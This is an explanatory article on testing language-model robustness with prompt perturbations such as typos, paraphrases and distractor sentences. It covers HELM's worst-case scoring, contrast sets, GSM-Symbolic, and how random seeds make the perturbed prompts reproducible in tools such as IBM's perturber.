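# Perturbing Prompts to Test Language Model Robustness: Typos and Other Input Changes, Random Seeds, and Comparison with the Unperturbed Baseline

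## What a perturbation test is, and the kinds of change it uses

A perturbation test checks whether a language model still gives the same answer after a change to the prompt that should make no difference. The change, called a perturbation, may be a typo, a doubled space, a new layout or a rewording of the question. Researchers run these tests because benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions behind most published scores, consist largely of clean, edited text, whereas people type in a hurry and paste text from many sources.

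ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions with multiple-choice answers, contains a very short question that shows the idea:

- Clean: "What best describes skin?"
- With two typos: "Whaft best describeSS skin?"

*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper on an IBM tool that perturbs prompts, describes a model that correctly chose "flexible" for the original question. The model chose "brittle" for a perturbed version that few people would hesitate over.

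### From one edit to a score

The test has four steps: perturb, run, score and compare. A program edits only the question. The answer options, the correct answer and the template (the fixed wording and layout around each question) stay exactly the same. A random generator usually decides which letters to change, and anyone with the same program and the seed (the number that starts the generator) can reproduce the typos. The same model then receives the original and edited versions under the same settings.

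The scorer is a program or a second model that extracts an answer and judges it. In Tran's example, the scorer takes the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, adjusts it for the option's length, and treats the option with the highest adjusted value as the model's choice, so the model does not write anything. In other tests, the model writes freely and the scorer has to find the answer in the text, which is another possible source of error.

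The result on the clean prompts is the baseline. A perturbed score of 70 per cent means little without it, because the model might score 71 or 90 on clean text. For a single question, the comparison shows either no change or a flip, which is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For a whole benchmark, the drop is the baseline score minus the perturbed score, in percentage points. Realistic typos produced an average drop of 2.3 points over the 1,172 questions in Tran's study, a net loss of about 27 questions. Tran chose the skin question to illustrate a flip, so it cannot show how common flips are. It is also heavily perturbed, with errors in two of its four words. Testers call the share of the text that is changed the perturbation rate. The rate needs a unit, because errors in 50 per cent of words affect a much smaller share of the letters.

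Perturbation testing is older than today's chat assistants. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) fed misspelt German to translation systems. One system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, fell from 34.2 to 10.7 when about 40 per cent of the words had real human errors, and to 0.6 when every word had a keyboard slip. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed from software engineering to build CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in a way that doesn't affect the correct label, and require the model's prediction to stay the same (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023).

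### What a typo does to the tokens

Most language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, rather than letter by letter. A separate program called a tokenizer, whose vocabulary is fixed before the model's training starts, splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model uses each number to look up a vector (a list of values) in a table, and works with those vectors from then on.

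The usual way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding. It starts from small symbols, such as single characters, and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare strings, including most misspelt words, stay split into several.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) shows this with the word "doctor", which is a single token for GPT-4o's tokenizer. If the last two letters are swapped, that tokenizer splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model then can't use the vector it learned for "doctor". It has to work out the word from fragments that appeared mostly in other contexts during training, and some fragments are rare in any context. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", with an extra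 "s", which can produce the rare token "sembly".

Models can often recover a word that has been split into unfamiliar tokens. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan, Oren and colleagues took correctly spelt words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split them into two to five pieces. At the best layer, the model's internal state at the last piece was closest to the vector of the original word for more than 80 per cent of the words. When a typo had caused the split, the figure was about 40 per cent, so the wrong letters do harm beyond the split itself. Llama 2 is an old model, and *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports that larger models cope better with typos, though errors remained in all the families it tested, including Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4.

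A second experiment, by Altıntaş and colleagues, suggests the same thing. They trained fourteen small models that differ only in their tokenizers. One uses the tokenizer of ByT5, which splits all text into single bytes. In English a byte is roughly one letter, so there are no whole-word tokens for a typo to break up. On English questions with typos, scanning errors, look-alike letters and bad spacing, that model still lost 14 per cent of its clean accuracy, compared with an average of 15 per cent across all fourteen models. On spelling and grammar mistakes it lost only 4 per cent, compared with an average of 11 per cent.

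Some errors change a model's answer without splitting any word into more tokens. Six of the fourteen models failed to complete "The number of days in a week is" correctly when "week" was changed to "weak", although both words are single tokens. Tran also found that replacing a word with one it is easily confused with could change an answer while leaving the number of tokens the same. A model may read "weak" literally, whereas a person would infer "week" from the rest of the sentence.

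### Nine families of perturbation

Typing errors form one perturbation family, a group of perturbations that change the same aspect of the input. There is no standard list of families. Tran's catalogue sorts 68 perturbations into 11 families, while *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark from Meta, uses four. The table uses the skin question as its running example and lists nine families, which cover most ordinary variation in a prompt.

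| Family | Example | What a changed answer would suggest | How safe is the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and typing errors | What best decsribes skin? | The model leans on familiar spellings and familiar tokens | Usually safe; unsafe where the slip makes another word or hits a number or formula |
| Word edits: synonyms, splits, dropped words | What best portrays skin? What best desc ribes skin? | The answer hangs on particular words more than on their sense | Splits are mostly safe; synonyms and dropped words need a check |
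| Case, spacing and punctuation | WHAT BEST DESCRIBES SKIN | Conventions that readers ignore affect the answer | Safe in plain prose; unsafe in code, formulas and pairs such as "US" and "us" |
| Layout and template | "Question:" becomes "Q)", and the options share one line | Part of the score belongs to the template | Safe, as long as the scorer still recognises the answer |
| Padding at the ends | Five quotation marks before and after the question | Stray characters at the edges affect how the model handles everything between them | Safe |
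| Paraphrase | Which word gives the best description of skin? | The model has tied its answer to one phrasing | Fairly safe after a check, but the new wording may be easier or harder |
| Added context or persona | You are a retired bus driver. What best describes skin? | Role or tone influences a fact that does not depend on either | Safe for a question with one right answer; doubtful for advice |
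| Irrelevant sentences | My neighbour sold his bicycle. What best describes skin? | The model fails to set aside material with no bearing on the question | Safe if the sentence is plainly unconnected; weaker if it brings in a figure that could belong to the problem |
| Order of answer options | "Flexible" moves from B to D | Position counts as well as content | Safe, except with options such as "all of the above" |

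The last column matters when interpreting a result, because if an edit changes the question, a changed answer may be correct. Romanou and colleagues define meaning-preserving edits by the task alone. The expected answer must stay the same, and the question must keep all the information needed to reach it. They checked the four kinds of edit most likely to break this rule, which were typos, word splits, word merges and the deletion of stop words (small words such as "of" and "to"). GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs of original and edited questions and found five in which the edit had removed something crucial. Three human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94 per cent of cases. The failures came from edits to words that are essential to a question's logic, such as a split inside "greater than".

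An older study with human readers found more problems with word edits. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, showed 20 people original texts beside perturbed ones. The participants judged that 94 per cent of texts kept their meaning after character edits, repeated words, or changes to the number or tense of a verb. For deleted words, synonyms, negation and altered word order, they judged that only 39 per cent still made sense and fitted the original label, 12 per cent made sense but needed a different label, and 49 per cent no longer meant anything useful.

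Much of the gap between the two checks probably comes from the edits. Romanou and colleagues removed only stop words, while Moradi and Samwald deleted words at random and also added negation to test whether a model would follow the change. "How much a ticket for the Titanic?" is clumsy but clear despite the missing word, whereas adding "not" to get "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" changes the question, so a model that kept answering "Mars" would be wrong. Moradi and Samwald therefore checked the samples for the riskier word edits by hand before scoring any model, spending about a minute on each.

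Whether a perturbation passes also depends on what the judge is asked. Tran asked a model whether the original and perturbed texts meant the same thing, which is a stricter test than whether the correct answer stays the same. Layout changes and padding passed every time and word edits passed 74 per cent of the time, but added context scored low, since a persona or an emotional plea alters the message as a whole. (The test used only six input texts, so the figures are rough.) Under the task-based rule, the sentence about being a retired bus driver is harmless, because the correct answer is that skin is flexible, whoever asks. In a request for medical or financial advice, the same sentence might justify a different reply, and a tester would have to decide whether it does before calling the change brittleness.

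Testers often use a language model to write paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that this may make questions easier, because the rewrite tends towards standard phrasing and models may handle model-written text better than human text. A small drop in performance after paraphrasing is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a small drop after typos.

### Ordinary variation and the search for the worst edit

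In all the tests above, the tester chooses the edits without looking at how the model responds. The edits may come from a random generator or from records of real mistakes. Belinkov and Bisk, for instance, collected French errors from Wikipedia's edit history and Czech ones from essays by language learners. Real mistakes are more varied than those a simple program produces. The Czech essays had wrong inflections and confused consonants as well as typing slips. But real mistakes are available only for words that somebody has already misspelt in a corpus, while a program can generate typos in any text.

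A program can search for the most damaging edit by trying many changes and using the model's output to find the one that does the most harm. Such searches belong to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model fail. Moradi and Samwald object that these examples are worst cases, rare in real use, and that most methods for finding them need access to the model's weights.

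A random test and a search for damaging edits can give very different results for the same model. Suppose each random typo has an independent 3 per cent chance of turning a right answer wrong. A test that draws one typo per question will find failures on about 3 per cent of the questions. A search that may try 20 typos on each question will find at least one failure on 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent, of them. The first figure estimates how often a careless user gets a worse answer, which a company needs to know before releasing a model to customers. The second measures how easily someone looking for a damaging edit can find one. It grows with the number of attempts, so it cannot be used to forecast everyday errors. The random test, however, can miss a rare edit with serious consequences.

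A worst-case score over a short, fixed list of ordinary edits lies between the two. The benchmark suite HELM uses such a score, in which a question counts as right only if the model answers every tested version correctly.

Tran's catalogue counts a surface change as ordinary variation if a real user could produce it and it leaves the meaning unchanged. Replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter qualifies, even though fraudsters use the same trick, because the text still reads the same and contains no new instruction. Invisible characters that spell out an extra command for the model do not qualify.

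## HELM: mild errors and the worst version of each question

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) made typo tests part of a general benchmark called HELM, developed at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The study tested 30 models on 16 core tasks, including question answering, search, summarisation and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Most benchmarks at the time measured accuracy and left other qualities to separate datasets, but HELM measured accuracy and robustness on the same questions in 14 of the 16 tasks.

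### The standard mixture

HELM perturbs each question in four steps. The table shows a short sentence after each step, with dots marking the spaces in the last row.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | She is already at the library. |
| Convert to lowercase | she is already at the library. |
| Contract common phrases | she's already at the library. |
| Misspell each word with probability 0.1 | she's aready at the library. |
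| Replace each space with zero to three spaces | she's··aready·at···thelibrary. |

The first two steps always give the same result, while the other two depend on a random number generator. In the third step, the program looks up each word in a list of common misspellings. If the word is listed, it has a 10% chance of being replaced with a misspelling. Many words aren't listed, so a 20-word question gets fewer than two misspellings on average.

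The last step has two published versions. Liang and colleagues describe one to three spaces, whereas HELM's current documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, gives zero to three, and zero spaces merge neighbouring words. If the four lengths are equally likely, a quarter of the gaps disappear, or about five in a 20-word question. Extra spaces leave every word intact, but merging words gives the tokenizer unfamiliar strings. Anyone comparing a new run with the 2022 scores should first check which range each used.

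HELM takes its misspellings from a Wikipedia list, which it reverses to map each correct word to its common misspellings, such as "available" to "availible". A separate HELM routine imitates typing errors by replacing random letters with those on neighbouring keys. In Stanford CRFM's example, "After their marriage" becomes "Aftrr theif marriage" and the surname "Karvelas" becomes "Karcelas".

Both kinds of error are often called typos, but they test different things. The list holds common human mistakes, which probably appear in a model's training data, and it leaves most names unchanged. The keyboard routine can change any word, including a name that the answer depends on, and the resulting strings may be new to the model. A good score on the standard mixture therefore doesn't show that a model would handle keyboard slips.

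The documentation still describes the mixture as HELM's canonical robustness test, but it now lists many other perturbations, including filler words, synonyms and translation. A tester might leave synonyms out of a mild mixture because they can change a sentence's meaning. In the documentation's example, "This was a good movie, would watch again" becomes "This was a dependable movie, would determine again". HELM also has a Chinese mixture, whose typos replace words with similar-sounding ones. In one example, "I want to buy a new phone" ends with the word for "collect" instead of "phone". Because the error is a real word, a spell checker that looks at each word separately would miss it.

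### Why HELM kept to mild errors and clear answers

Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether everyday errors make a model noticeably worse, so they chose changes that people commonly make. A search for the most damaging edits would have needed many more queries, and the evaluation already took about 17 million. For the same reason, they combined the changes into one mixture, which takes far fewer queries than testing each separately. But if the score drops, nobody can tell from it whether the capitals, contractions, misspellings or spaces were responsible.

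They applied the mixture only to question answering, search and text classification, where the correct answer stays the same however the question is typed. They left out summarisation because they saw no uniform way to decide how the reference text should change. For example, if an article contains a misspelled word, a good summary might correct it or copy it, and a metric that counts matching words would give the two summaries different scores.

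### The worst-case score

HELM marks every version of a question, including the clean one, and keeps the lowest mark. The worst-case score is the average of these lowest marks:

worst-case score = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ m(i, j)

Here n is the number of questions, and m(i, j) is the mark for version j of question i. When every mark is either right or wrong, a question counts as wrong if the model gets any version of it wrong. The set always includes the clean version, so the worst-case score can't exceed the baseline, and it doesn't rise when a perturbation turns a wrong answer into a right one.

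The score also depends on the number of versions. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of answering each version of a question correctly, independently of the others. If there are five versions, its chance of answering all of them correctly is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

| Versions of each question | Questions with every version correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
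| 20 | 36% |

The edits do no harm in this example, because the model is right 95 per cent of the time on both clean and perturbed text. The score falls only because each extra version is another chance to fail. A tester who compared the 77 per cent with a single clean run would report an 18-point drop that the typos did not cause. A fair baseline also requires five correct answers, from five runs of the clean question. If that baseline is 77 per cent, a perturbed result of 77 means the typos made no difference, and a result of 65 means they lowered the score by 12 points.

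A model's answers to different versions of the same question are rarely independent. A model might correctly answer every version of 95 per cent of the questions and miss every version of the rest, so its worst-case score would stay at 95 per cent however many versions the tester added. Most models probably fall between this case and full independence, so a worst-case score over two versions is not comparable with one over ten, and a published score should include the number of versions.

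Some later tools avoid the problem by reporting the change in the score. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon library that, like HELM, checks whether typos make a model worse at a task, but measures how much its performance changes. The library's tests include summarisation, which HELM left out. When Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues compared seven models on question answering, the more accurate models generally had larger drops, because a model that gets few answers right on clean text cannot fall far. They therefore also looked at the drop as a share of the clean score.

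### What HELM found in 2022

More accurate models tended to be more robust, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on both measures. In question answering, the models generally lost between 5 and 10 points. Liang and colleagues thought the close link between accuracy and robustness was partly a result of how they measured robustness. A model with low accuracy cannot have a high worst-case score, so some link is inevitable.

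The size of the drop varied widely between models and tasks:

| Model | Task | Baseline | Worst-case score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNLG v2 (Microsoft and Nvidia) | NarrativeQA, questions about stories | 72.6 | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| TNLG v2 | CivilComments, spotting toxic comments | 60.1 | 40.9 | 19.2 |
| Cohere xlarge | MS MARCO, ranking search results | 33.1 | 25.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 94.8 | 91.2 | 3.6 |

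GPT-NeoX lost 3.6 points on film reviews, a large drop for that task, where text-davinci-002 lost less than one point. GPT-NeoX ranked second for accuracy on the task but outside the top ten for robustness.

If HELM scored one clean and one perturbed version of each question, inconsistency alone could explain TNLG v2's drop on CivilComments but not its drop on NarrativeQA. On NarrativeQA, two unrelated attempts, each as good as the model's clean answers, would give a worst-case score of at least 0.726², or 53 per cent. The actual score was 38.9 per cent, so the input errors must have made the answers worse. The same calculation for CivilComments gives 36 per cent, which is below the actual score of 40.9 per cent, so the model's perturbed answers could have been just as accurate as its clean ones.

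CivilComments also shows that similar baseline scores can accompany very different worst-case scores. Meta's OPT model scored 51.3 per cent on comments that mention Black people and 50.8 per cent on comments that mention White people, both close to guessing. Its worst-case scores were 8.8 and 24.3 per cent, respectively. Independent random guesses on two versions of a comment would both be right a quarter of the time, so 24.3 per cent is about what guessing would give. The 8.8 per cent score is far lower, which suggests that the perturbations systematically pushed the model away from its earlier answers on comments that mention Black people.

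Baseline scores also varied with the solved examples in the prompt. HELM's prompts usually contained five, and the researchers repeated the evaluations with three different sets. For most models, the typical gap between the best and worst set was under 3 points, but an older OpenAI model, davinci, scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 on one question-answering task. A perturbed run needs the same examples as its baseline, because otherwise a change of examples could look like an effect of typos.

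All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are a record of that period and say little about current systems.

### Edits that should change the answer

A model can pass a typo test by ignoring the question. One that always answers "yes" scores 50 per cent on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, with or without typos. Its score doesn't drop at all, which is the best possible result.

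To catch such a model, the tester makes a small edit that does change the correct answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes too. HELM did this with contrast sets, which are existing questions edited by the people who built the original datasets. One original question asks whether "Fate and the Furious" is the last movie in a series, and the answer is no. The edited question asks whether it is the first of multiple movies, and the answer becomes yes. Another edit turns a hostile film review into a favourable one while keeping as much of the original text as possible.

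Liang and colleagues again gave credit only when the model got every version right. The model that always says "yes" would score zero, because each pair has one "yes" and one "no". Some real models came close to this. GPT-J was right on 55 per cent of the original questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but scored only 3.6 per cent when it also had to get the edited versions right. On film reviews, OpenAI's small babbage model fell from 52 to 8.6 per cent. Both models were probably giving much the same answer regardless of the text.

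Strong models also lost more accuracy on the contrast sets than under the typo mixture. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University, had the highest accuracy on film reviews. It lost only 1.7 points under the typo mixture but fell from 95.6 to 86.9 per cent on the contrast sets. Liang and colleagues concluded that automatic perturbations may underestimate how brittle models are. Contrast sets take a lot of work, however, because a person has to write each edit and work out the new answer, and HELM had them for only two tasks.

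Neither test can replace the other. A model that changed its answer after every edit would do well on yes-or-no contrast sets, as long as its first answer was right, but would fail badly when the edits were typos.

### New names and numbers in arithmetic problems

Edits that change the answer are easier to make in arithmetic, because a program can calculate the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and replaced the names and numbers with variables. Each question became a template with rules, for instance that the numbers must divide evenly so that the answer is whole. They generated 50 versions of each question, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

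The same patterns can serve both kinds of test, because changing a name doesn't affect the answer but changing a number usually does. The models' average scores stayed close to their scores on the original questions when only the names changed, but fell further and varied more when the numbers changed. Memory could explain this, since a model that had seen a question and its answer in training could still give the right answer after "Sophie" became "Emma", but the remembered answer would be wrong once the numbers changed.

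Mirzadeh and colleagues also suspected that the original questions had leaked into the training data. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Harder arithmetic is a less likely explanation, because the researchers kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that the models could still do the sums. The drops were negligible for Llama3-8B and GPT-4o, but noticeably larger for Gemma2-9B and several of Microsoft's Phi models.

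They also drew a stronger conclusion, that the models were matching patterns and not reasoning. Part of their evidence was the spread across the 50 tests, where the gap between best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gaps of this size can arise by chance. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically lie about 18 points apart. The spread shows that the models were unreliable at problems with a fixed method, but not why. The fall in their average scores when the numbers were changed is better evidence that familiarity was helping them.

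The largest drops came from adding a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, Phi-3-mini's performance fell by more than 65 per cent, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, also declined significantly. Showing some of the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra sentence made little difference, although a few weaker models did much better.

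Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the correct answer does not change. The models may have made the mistake because school problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed for the solution. The results are for models from 2024 and earlier. The patterns are public, so later models may have seen them in training, but a tester can still generate numbers that no published version contains.

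## IBM's perturber: how a seed reproduces the same typos

A program that adds typos to a benchmark, or puts new numbers into its maths problems, makes hundreds of small random choices. Using the same seed makes the program repeat those choices, so another researcher can repeat the test exactly.

### From a seed to a typo

Ordinary programs have no real source of chance, because the same instructions and starting point always lead to the same result. They use a pseudo-random generator instead, which stores a number (its state) and applies fixed arithmetic to get the next one. The seed sets the first state. A toy generator might multiply the state by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. With a seed of 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. The numbers look irregular, but the same seed produces the same sequence every time, on any computer.

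Python's built-in generator works on the same principle with a much larger state, and scales its results to lie between 0 and 1. With a seed of 0, its first three numbers are 0.844, 0.758 and 0.421. A simple typo routine could use them to edit "What best describes skin?" by multiplying each number by the count of available options and rounding up:

- **Word:** 0.844 × 4 words = 3.38, which gives the fourth word, "skin".
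- **Letter:** 0.758 × 4 letters = 3.03, which gives the fourth letter, "n".
- **Replacement:** the letters around "n" on the keyboard are b, h, j and m, and 0.421 × 4 = 1.68, which gives the second of them, "h".

The result is "What best describes skih?", and it will be the same whenever this routine starts from a seed of 0. Other seeds lead to other typos:

| Seed | First three numbers | Choices | Result |
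|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844, 0.758, 0.421 | word 4, letter 4, neighbour 2 | What best describes skih? |
| 1 | 0.134, 0.847, 0.764 | word 1, letter 4, neighbour 4 | Whay best describes skin? |
| 42 | 0.639, 0.025, 0.275 | word 3, letter 1, neighbour 2 | What best eescribes skin? |

The seed fixes only the random numbers, and the typos also depend on how the routine uses them. If the routine listed the neighbours of "n" in keyboard order (h, j, b, m) instead of alphabetically, a seed of 0 would give "skij". HELM's keyboard routine comes from an older collection called NL-Augmenter, but Stanford CRFM changed the table of neighbouring keys. The new table has only directly adjacent keys, leaves out special characters such as commas, and no longer lists a letter as its own replacement. The same seed can therefore produce different typos in HELM and NL-Augmenter.

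### One perturbation per call

Researchers often write their own perturbation code, so "typos" in one study may not mean the same edits as in another. Tran built perturber partly because of these differences. It gives each perturbation a fixed name and definition. It doesn't run the model under test or score answers, so a tester can add it to an existing evaluation.

Each call applies one perturbation and takes four main inputs: the text, the perturbation's name, its parameters (such as how many quotation marks to add) and the seed. The tool resets its random generators to the seed before every call, and uses a seed of 0 if the caller doesn't supply one. It doesn't use the clock or anything else that changes from run to run. The same four inputs should therefore give the same perturbed text, whatever the program did beforehand.

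When several parts of a program call the tool at once, a lock makes them go through this step one at a time. Without the lock, one call could reset the generator and a second could take a number from it before the first had finished, so the first call's typos would depend on timing.

A tester can use perturber as a Python library, from the command line or over a network. All three methods call the same function, so a team working in another programming language can get the same typos as a team working in Python.

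Tran checked both claims. All 63 perturbations that follow fixed rules gave identical output in 20 repeats across five seeds. The library and the network service also returned identical output in all 378 comparisons, which matches 63 perturbations on each of the six texts in the test set. A further 16 perturbations, which ask a language model to rewrite the text, are outside the guarantee. (The total of 79 is larger than the public catalogue of 68, probably because it also counts ten perturbations taken from Brittlebench and one that IBM withholds because of its licence.)

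The checks are good evidence that the seed controls all the randomness, but they are narrow. Some of the 63, such as converting text to capitals, make no random choices and could hardly fail. The six texts may not cover unusual input, such as a very long question or one in a language without spaces. Rerunning one version of the software also can't show whether the next version will produce the same typos.

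Tran also checked whether each perturbation responds to the seed as described in its catalogue entry, and all of them did. If an entry wrongly listed a perturbation as seed-dependent, a tester who ran five seeds to see how much the score varied would be using the same text each time, and the score would look more stable than it is.

Testers can check the ten Brittlebench perturbations more strictly, because perturber can run both Brittlebench's original code and its own version of each perturbation. They can run both versions with the same seed and compare the outputs. The outputs will match only if both versions use the random numbers in the same order and for the same purpose, so a match is strong evidence that perturber's version is faithful to the original.

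### One generator for a whole benchmark

A simpler program would set the seed once, before the first question. It would reproduce the same typos as long as nothing about the benchmark changed. But the typos in each question would depend on all the questions before it, because the program would draw its random numbers from one continuous sequence.

The table shows the results of the three-number routine on three questions from ARC-Challenge. For the first two columns of results, the program sets the seed to 0 once. For the last column, it resets the seed to 0 before each question.

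| Question | Seed set once | Seed set once, second question removed | Seed set before each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What best describes skin? | What best describes skih? | What best describes skih? | What best describes skih? |
| Which is a chemical change? | Which ie a chemical change? | (removed) | Which is a chemical chanhe? |
| Which is a renewable resource? | Which is a rehewable resource? | Which ie a renewable resource? | Which is a renewable resourfe? |

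Removing the second question gives its random numbers to the third, and the typo moves from "renewable" to "is". In a full benchmark, every later question would change in the same way. If a tester removes one faulty question and the score moves by a point, some of that change could come from new typos in the later questions. Reordering the questions also changes the typos, as does running only the second half of a benchmark after a crash.

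Changing the program can cause the same problem. NVIDIA's *Random Number Generation & Reproducibility*, a guide to a tool that tests the speed of model servers, lists adding a new random choice to an existing generator as a common mistake, because it shifts every later value. A typo routine that starts drawing a fourth number, perhaps to decide whether to double a letter, would change every typo after the first.

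Resetting the seed before each question solves this, and perturber does it automatically. The drawback is that every question gets the same three random numbers, so the typos fall in similar positions. In the last column of the table, all three are near the end of the last word. A first number of 0.844 always picks a word late in the question, such as the 17th of 20, and never the first word unless the question has only one.

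The typos are therefore correlated, and using more questions doesn't correct for this. Suppose a model copes well with typos near the end of a question but badly with typos near the start. A test that only puts typos near the end will underestimate the drop in performance, whether it has 100 questions or 10,000. With independent typos, some would fall early and some late, and the average would reflect both.

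The result can be worse if a program decides word by word whether to add a typo. Suppose it draws a random number for each word and edits the word if the number is below 0.1, so that it edits 10 per cent of words on average. With a seed of 0, none of Python's first 20 random numbers is below 0.25. A program that reset the seed to 0 before each question would therefore leave every question of up to 20 words unchanged. The tester would then report that typos had no effect, although most of the prompts contained no typos.

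perturber's routines may use their random numbers differently, so this exact failure need not occur there. But 0 is also perturber's default, and anyone who leaves the seed out will give every question the same random numbers. Repeated seeds have caused trouble in published data too. RaymondLi's *perturbed_humaneval*, a collection of altered programming problems on the website Hugging Face, has four archives of perturbed prompts. The uploader later replaced two of them with the note "fix identical seeds". The note doesn't explain the fault, but the likeliest one is that versions meant to differ had received the same random choices.

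### A separate seed for each question

The remedy is to calculate a different seed for each question from information that doesn't depend on the question's place in the list:

```
function perturb_question(question, master_seed, name, version):
    label = master_seed + "|" + question.id + "|" + name + "|" + version
    seed  = number made from SHA-256(label)
    rng   = new generator started with seed
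    return apply(name, question.text, rng)
```

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed size. The same text always gives the same number, and a small change to the text gives an unrelated one. Each question therefore gets its own random numbers, which stay the same when other questions are removed or moved. The tester chooses only the master seed, and changing it gives new typos throughout the benchmark.

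The hash has to give the same result on every computer and in every run. Python's built-in hash for text doesn't, because by default it changes each time Python starts. The label also needs its dividers. Without them, the labels for master seed 1 with question 23 and master seed 12 with question 3 would both begin with "123", and the two questions could get the same typos.

Each question's identifier must stay the same when other questions are added or removed. If the identifier is just the row number, removing the second question gives its identifier to the third, and the original problem returns. Benchmarks often provide permanent identifiers. Where they don't, a tester can use a hash of the original question's text.

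Including the perturbation's name in the label keeps different perturbations from sharing random numbers. Including the version number is more debatable. If a programmer corrects one entry in the keyboard table, most typos could stay the same, but a new version number in the label changes all of them. This makes it obvious that the two sets of prompts differ, but it prevents a direct comparison between them. A tester who wants to measure the effect of the correction could leave the version out of the label and record it separately.

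Tools built for other purposes use similar methods. NVIDIA's tool applies SHA-256 to the main seed and a name for each random feature, such as the length of a prompt. Nengo's `pytest_rng.plugin`, which supplies random numbers to software tests, hashes each test's unique name and a piece of text that the user can change. It keeps only the first eight hexadecimal digits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds. If this method were used for the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, the chance that any two would share a seed would be about 1 in 6,000, and the only effect would be related typos in those two questions.

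perturber works with this method but doesn't carry it out. The program that calls it has to calculate each question's seed and pass it on.

### Glitchlings and HELM

Glitchlings, another Python library for corrupting text, handles more of the seeding itself. According to its *Determinism Guide*, each perturbation has its own random number generator. When a user combines several perturbations, the library calculates a seed for each from the master seed, the perturbation's name and its position in the list. Generating typos therefore doesn't use up random numbers that a later perturbation needs.

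Because the seed depends on a perturbation's position in the list, applying the same typo routine twice uses different random numbers for the two rounds, whereas the pseudocode above would use the same ones. But reordering the list changes the seeds, so if a user puts a new perturbation at the front, the existing ones may produce different typos.

The guide doesn't list a question identifier among the things that determine a seed. It shows two successive calls on "Hello world" giving the same output, but it also describes a reset command that brings back the original output, which would be unnecessary if every call started afresh. Before running a long benchmark, a user could perturb ten questions, remove one, perturb the rest again and check whether those nine come out the same.

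Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure*, an older guide to HELM's software, describes how HELM gives every question a unique identifier and then creates the perturbed copies. HELM could use this identifier to set a separate seed for each question, but the guide doesn't explain whether it does. Stanford CRFM's list of perturbations shows a probability setting for typos but no seed. Someone who wants to recreate HELM's prompts should therefore use the same version of its code rather than rebuild the typos from the written description.

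### How the same seed can give different text

Separate seeds don't help if the program also uses another source of randomness. Python has a global generator that any code can use, including code in libraries. If a library draws a number from it, every later choice that uses the generator changes. Setting one seed may also leave other generators unseeded. Meta's *Source code for ax.utils.common.random* sets three seeds, one each for Python, the numerical library NumPy and the machine-learning library PyTorch. Giving each perturbation a private generator avoids the problem, as long as the perturbation never uses the global ones.

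The same seed can produce different typos if a program picks words from an unordered collection. For example, a program might store the distinct words in a question in a Python set and pick the second. A set has no guaranteed order, so the second word could be "skin" in one run and "best" in the next, even with the same random number. Glitchlings' developers recommend sorting the words first. They also recommend sorting word lists loaded from files, because different computers may return files in a different order.

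Large tests often divide their questions among several worker processes. If each process starts with a copy of the same random number generator, they all make the same random choices. A discussion on PyTorch's forum, *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations*, describes this fault in image processing and includes a short program that reproduces it with three workers.

Giving each worker its own seed removes the duplicates but can make the typos depend on how the work is divided. Ray, a system for dividing data processing among many computers, can build a task's random number generator from the task's number and a base seed. If a tester ran the same benchmark with eight tasks instead of four, many questions would move to a task with a different number and could get different typos. Seeds based on question identifiers avoid this, since it doesn't matter which worker handles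 a question. NVIDIA's tool uses a simpler method, generating all the prompts before any worker starts. The workers then only send finished text, so their speed and order can't affect it.

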